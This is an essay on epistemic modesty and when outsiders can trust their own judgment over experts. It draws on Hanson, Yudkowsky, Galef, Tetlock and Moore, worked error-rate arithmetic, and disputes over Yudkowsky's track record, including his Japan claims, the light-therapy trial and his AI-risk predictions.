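On Overcoming Bias, Hanson mainly objects that people can't easily tell whether they reason well enough to disagree with experts. Yudkowsky lists signs of good reasoning, such as knowing how to update on evidence and how to abandon sunk costs. Hanson replies that Yudkowsky offers no evidence that people who show these signs judge disputes better, let alone well enough to disagree confidently with experts. Judging better than the general public isn't enough, because the experts in a dispute probably do that too.

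Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he says that in many laboratory tests about 10% of undergraduates don't show the bias being tested, and that with practice he could hope to match the least overconfident tenth. But matching them would show only that he does better than most students.

Hanson guesses that Yudkowsky really believes he and his friends care more about the truth than other people do. He says people on many sides of many disputes believe this about themselves. He makes an exception for people attempting a major discovery, who may do well to assume they're better judges than others, at least within their own subject.

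The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Hanson was holding Yudkowsky to a standard of proof that nobody applies to experts. He also argued that your opinion can count even if you're no better than the experts, as long as you've noticed something they haven't taken into account. The arithmetic partly supports him. If two equally good experts disagree, their opinions cancel out, so if you judge independently and are right 60% of the time, you can be 60% confident in the side you choose. But if you disagree with a single expert who is right 80% of the time, the chance that the expert is right only falls to 73%. And if you formed your view by reading one side's blog, your judgment isn't independent, and you may just be counting that side twice.

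In their 2018 discussion, Lewis and Habryka compared two examples. In one, a man with a notebook says he has disproved the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Lewis would tell him he was wrong without opening the notebook, and Habryka seemed happy to agree, because mathematicians have reliable methods. In the other, someone searches the internet for a while and concludes, contrary to the CIA, that Iraq has no chemical or nuclear weapons. Habryka would give a stranger who said this a 20% or 30% chance of being right, because he has never heard of a large group of experts who reliably get such questions right.

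Lewis would give the search almost no weight, since thousands of people had already looked into the question, many of them for far longer. He argued that your own two-hour search shouldn't change your mind if a stranger's wouldn't. Habryka answered that he might know how a friend reasons but not how a professor does, and that a friend who makes rough numerical estimates and separates causes from correlations may do better than the professor. Lewis said he would take such people more seriously if they had a public record of getting things right across many subjects, but he didn't usually see one.

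Mowshowitz returned to the subject in a later post, after Yudkowsky described an argument with the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner about how soon powerful AI would arrive. In Yudkowsky's partly fictionalised version, Aschenbrenner asks Yudkowsky why he isn't moving towards the views of all the smart people. Mowshowitz agrees that you should probably split the difference with a peer whose reasons you haven't heard, but says that once you have heard them, you should judge the reasons themselves. He adds that if you understand both the question and why someone holds an opinion on it, the opinion may no longer be evidence. He sees modesty as a method for when you can't give a question that much attention, which he admits is most of the time.

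One commenter replied that status can be evidence, and that whether credentials matter depends on what the person is offering. If someone says only "trust me, I'm an expert", their credentials are most of what you have to go on, but they don't need credentials if they show you an explicit disproof. The commenter thought credentials do matter for questions about the arrival of powerful AI, because much of the evidence isn't public and people inside the industry can see things that Yudkowsky can't.

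## Telling a real failure from overconfidence

Lewis would let outsiders overrule experts only if they can reliably identify the experts' mistakes. Even a good judge will find this hard when mistakes are rare, because there are many correct verdicts the judge could wrongly reject.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts give 1,000 verdicts and get 5% of them wrong. An outsider objects to 80% of the wrong verdicts but also to 10% of the correct ones. That makes 40 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones, so only about 30% of her objections are right. If the experts got 30% of their verdicts wrong, about 77% of her objections would be right, even with no change in her skill.

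| Expert verdicts that are wrong | Correct objections | False alarms | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |

If she learns that an institution has bad incentives, she has some reason to think she's nearer the second row than the first. But she still doesn't know the error rate or which verdicts are wrong. And if she can come up with a story about bad incentives for every institution she looks at, she may think 77% of her objections are right when the true figure is 30%.

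In the first row, she would gain more from raising fewer false alarms than from spotting more errors. About 34% of her objections would be right if she spotted every error, compared with about 46% if she halved her false alarms instead. So she most needs a way to notice her bad objections and drop them.

### Checking your reasoning

Many disputes with experts are never clearly resolved, so it helps to have checks that don't depend on the outcome. Galef described several in an interview on the podcast World of DaaS. Her book contrasts a soldier, who defends a belief, with a scout, who tries to draw an accurate map. She credits the psychologist Tom Gilovich with observing that when we want to believe something, we ask whether we can believe it, and when we don't want to, we ask whether we must. Someone who wants the Shangri-La Diet to work may ask only whether doctors could have missed it,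 and Yudkowsky's account of bad incentives makes it easy to answer yes.

Galef suggests changing one detail and seeing whether your reaction changes. If you think critics are overreacting to something a politician from your party did, you can imagine that a politician you hate had done it. Galef has often found that she would then have demanded that the politician be punished. The dieter could ask whether the same argument about doctors would persuade him to try a diet he found disgusting. Galef also asks herself how bad it would be if she were wrong. She usually decides that it wouldn't be so bad, which makes it easier for her to consider whether she is wrong.

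Another of her checks is to ask what would change your mind. In *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, she called the answer a *crux*, an underlying belief that your view depends on. She was hosting dinners where thoughtful people who disagreed looked for their cruxes. One dinner was about whether tech companies do serious harm by keeping people hooked on their devices. Galef doubted it, but said she would worry much more if there were solid research linking apps to depression or anxiety.

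Wiblin suspected that people's views come from a thousand small experiences, so changing any one belief wouldn't matter much. Galef agreed that two people rarely share a single crux that would reverse both their opinions, but at that dinner they had found three or four that would at least have made people less confident. She also thought that effective altruists and people interested in rationality sometimes trust explicit arguments too much, and that if the conclusion of a neat argument seems suspicious, they should find out why before accepting it.

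In her book, Galef separates epistemic confidence, which is how sure you are that something is true, from social confidence, which is how self-assured you seem. Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)* (2021) also covers this distinction. A doctor can say calmly and clearly that a treatment has a 60% chance of working, but a patient who doesn't separate the two types of confidence may prefer a blogger who sounds certain.

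In her book, Galef suggests measuring how sure you are of a belief by comparing it with an imaginary bet. Suppose you expect a drug trial to succeed. You can either win $1,000 if it does, or draw a ball from a bag and win $1,000 if it's red. Eight of the ten balls in the bag are red. If you would rather draw a ball, you're less than 80% sure of the trial. To learn whether you're still surer than you should be, you need to check your *calibration*, the match between your stated confidence and how often you're right. If you're well calibrated, about 80% of the things you're 80% sure of will turn out to be true.

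The psychologist Philip Tetlock runs forecasting teams that have won tournaments sponsored by the US government. In *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters*, he says that his best forecasters can distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty on the kinds of questions used in the tournaments. As Galef's guest on the Rationally Speaking episode *Phil Tetlock on “Superforecasting”* (2015), he discussed with her how far skill at predicting politics or economics carries over to other fields. This matters to outsiders because someone who is well calibrated on elections may not be on diets.

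Don Moore, Galef's guest a year later, has shown that a person can be overconfident in one way and underconfident in another. Moore (2008) distinguishes overestimating how well you did, overestimating how you compare with others, and being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate how well they did but underestimate how they compare with others. The third kind is the most persistent. So someone who answers Lewis's question "How are you better?" with proper humility may still be far too sure of their opinion.

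### Checking the results

Yudkowsky relies more on finding out what happens. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, he advises readers to learn how incentives make institutions better or worse, correct any habit of giving the same answer about all of them, and adjust their judgment as results come in. He says sensible people reject goblins because they opened the closet and didn't see any, not because believing in goblins is old-fashioned.

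He contrasts this with a choice described by the writer Ozy Brennan. Some people who decide that everyone in the world is insane expect to win big by being sane, like an investor who puts everything into a stock tip. Others conclude that they're probably insane too, and focus on avoiding bankruptcy. Yudkowsky thinks both groups should be finding out whether the tip is any good instead of deciding what kind of person to be.

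The book also advises betting on anything where you'll find out the answer, even if only one other person will bet against you, as practice in being neither overconfident nor underconfident. Yudkowsky follows this advice. In a comment on a post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017), he said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016. He had bet that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, wouldn't beat the champion Lee Sedol, and that Donald Trump wouldn't win the presidency. He lost the first because he expected slower progress in AI. But in both cases he was on the same side as Tetlock's best forecasters, so he didn't lose by being contrarian, and someone who deferred to the forecasters would have lost too.

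Results can also mislead. In Haas Podcasts' *How to be perfectly confident*, Moore recommends asking confident people for numerical claims that could be proved wrong. But he warns that rewarding every success and punishing every failure means rewarding luck.

Galef and Yudkowsky both explain bad judgment partly by incentives. Galef told Wiblin that for members of Congress, being accurate takes effort or makes them unpopular right away, while any benefit is uncertain and far off. Neither thinks you should avoid having opinions just because you aren't an expert, and both think fear of failure can be as harmful as overconfidence. Galef gives the example of a would-be founder who never starts her company because she realises it might fail and thinks that would be devastating.

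Galef and Yudkowsky differ over general reminders that you might be wrong. When Galef feels certain, she takes an outside view, remembers that she might be mistaken, and looks for more information. Yudkowsky worries that people who think this way will lower their confidence without examining the specific case. But Galef treats the reminder as a reason to investigate, so this objection doesn't apply to her.

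Tetlock is closer to Galef here. In a review of the book, the Bayesian Investor blog quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the outside view fails in novel situations because there may be no similar cases. Tetlock argues in his own book that nothing is completely unique, and that good forecasters search creatively for comparisons. He advises combining the inside and outside views. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky treats them too much as rivals, and that Tetlock knows more about the subject.

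### What became of the book's two examples

In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) compared official figures with Yudkowsky's claim that Japan's economy was shrinking until the central bank began printing much more money. He found that the economy hadn't been shrinking before 2013, except during the worldwide recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but he saw no significant change in the trend after the bank's new governor took over.

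Barnett didn't see much effect on unemployment either. An article that Yudkowsky cited as an update showed that more people of prime working age had joined the labour force, but Barnett thought the effect looked weak, and monetary policy doesn't usually target labour force participation. The bank's own target was 2% inflation, and Japan had no substantial, lasting rise in inflation until 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, but Barnett attributes this to a sales tax increase.

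Barnett doesn't think the bank was wrong to print more money, and he has no strong disagreement with Sumner's general views. His figures don't show that the policy failed either, since the economy might have done worse without it. As Tetlock points out, anyone who calls a past policy good or bad is making a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. But Yudkowsky offered the sudden change in growth as proof that he had been right, and without that change he has only the bloggers' arguments and their earlier predictions. Japan is therefore an unresolved case rather than a success.

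One reader who later reviewed the correction said Yudkowsky's older writings sometimes seem less well supported on a second reading, even when the conclusions still seem right. The reader didn't think Yudkowsky should spend his time on Japan's economy in 2013 and wasn't sure the mistake deserved a footnote, but wished for an editor to decide such things. People still cite the correction, including in a January 2026 EA Forum post about extraordinary claims.

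The light bulbs have held up better. The book inspired a randomised trial, and Yudkowsky helped the researchers find funding. In *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022) treated 62 patients for four weeks. Some spent at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home, and the others spent 30 minutes a day in front of a standard 10,000-lux lamp. Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. Among the patients with bright rooms, those with more light tended to improve more, though the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

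The bright rooms did about as well as the usual treatment, with no significant side effects, and patients didn't have to sit in front of a lamp. But everyone in the trial received some kind of light, so we can't tell how much they would have improved without it. The trial also didn't test whether a bright room helps people who, like Brienne, have already tried a lamp without success.

The idea was less new than Yudkowsky's search suggested. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm had built brightly lit rooms for experiments on hormones, and others later adapted them for treatment, according to *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life*. By 2008, six years before Brienne tried her lamp, such rooms were the most common way of giving light therapy in Sweden, according to *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder*. A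 modest person who assumed that doctors must have tried something like this would have been partly right. But treatment rooms didn't give patients bright light all day at home, which was the part Yudkowsky added.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Some of Yudkowsky's critics have asked how reliable his judgment is in general. In a 2022 post on the EA Forum, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk from AI. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die out soon. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's reputation had swayed many readers, since the piece contained few new arguments.

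Garfinkel listed dramatic predictions from each stage of Yudkowsky's career that turned out to be wrong or seemed overconfident. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

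After a long discussion, Garfinkel published some reservations about his post. He had picked the first examples that came to mind, and he thought he might have found others that reflected better on Yudkowsky if he had spent more time. He had called the examples cherry-picked but hadn't explained how he chose them, which he now considered a significant oversight. He also thought he should either have defended his conclusion about deference properly or left it out. But he still thought Yudkowsky had a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He rejected the suggestion that the nanotechnology prediction was like a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and spent years acting on such beliefs.

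One critic of the post argued that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly never made big claims. The critic accepted that there was a good case for calling Yudkowsky overconfident, but thought people should defer to him mainly about which ideas to take seriously, not about exact probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative. But people choosing careers or funding research also need to know whether the risk is closer to 5% or 99%, and the first person to notice a danger isn't necessarily the best judge of how large it is.

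The critic also pointed out that comparing public records favours people who say little, or who report a consensus instead of their own impressions. This is a problem for Lewis, who looks for a good public record but also advises people to share their unadjusted impressions. Anyone who does so will look more reckless in public than they are in practice.

In August 2023, an undergraduate made a harsher case on the forum in an essay called *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, which criticised Yudkowsky's views on consciousness, animal minds and decision theory. The argument about consciousness concerned "zombies", imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. Some philosophers think that if zombies are possible, consciousness can't be physical. Yudkowsky had written that the standard name for this position is epiphenomenalism,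 the view that consciousness has no physical effects. The student objected that you can believe both that consciousness isn't physical and that it affects the body.

Yudkowsky replied that the essay misrepresented him. He said he had meant only that philosophers are confused about what zombies would show, not that they openly argue from zombies to epiphenomenalism. He objected that the author made personal attacks before giving any evidence, and he declined to answer the rest in detail. He said he had taken the points in order, so readers could expect the later ones to be no better than the first.

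A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was far too confident on all three subjects, but thought the essay got some of the philosophy slightly wrong. The commenter sided with the student about zombies but considered Yudkowsky's mistake subtle. The commenter also noted that a leading journal had published a defence of the decision theory Yudkowsky worked on, written by Soares and a philosophy professor. Another reader said three examples couldn't show that someone who writes on so many subjects is frequently wrong. Someone else replied that these were among the subjects he is best known for.

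### Which cases to count

Garfinkel chose his examples to criticise Yudkowsky, while Yudkowsky chose his to support his own method. Suppose someone's objections to experts are right only 30% of the time, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. After ten objections, this person has about an 85% chance of having at least two successes to cite in a book. Over the same number of objections, someone who is right 70% of the time has the same chance of having at least two failures that a critic could cite.

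Even a perfect betting record may come from choosing bets carefully. Caplan had won all his bets, which impressed Yudkowsky so much that he asked to bet against him on the end of the world, half-jokingly hoping Caplan would win again. Caplan paid him $100 in 2017. If AI that doesn't share human goals hasn't ended the world by 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from a loan. Another commenter thought Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets. A third said he could win $1,000 by betting ten economists $100 each that the dollar wouldn't collapse, and still have no right to boast about his record.

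A short record can be informative if nobody selects what goes into it. Suppose the outsider in the first illustration writes down her next ten objections as she makes them and counts them all. She has about a 5% chance of getting six or more right if 30% of her objections are right in the long run, and about a 94% chance if 77% are. For this to work, she has to say in advance what would prove her wrong. In the case of Japan, she would have needed to choose growth, employment or inflation as the measure before the new governor took over.
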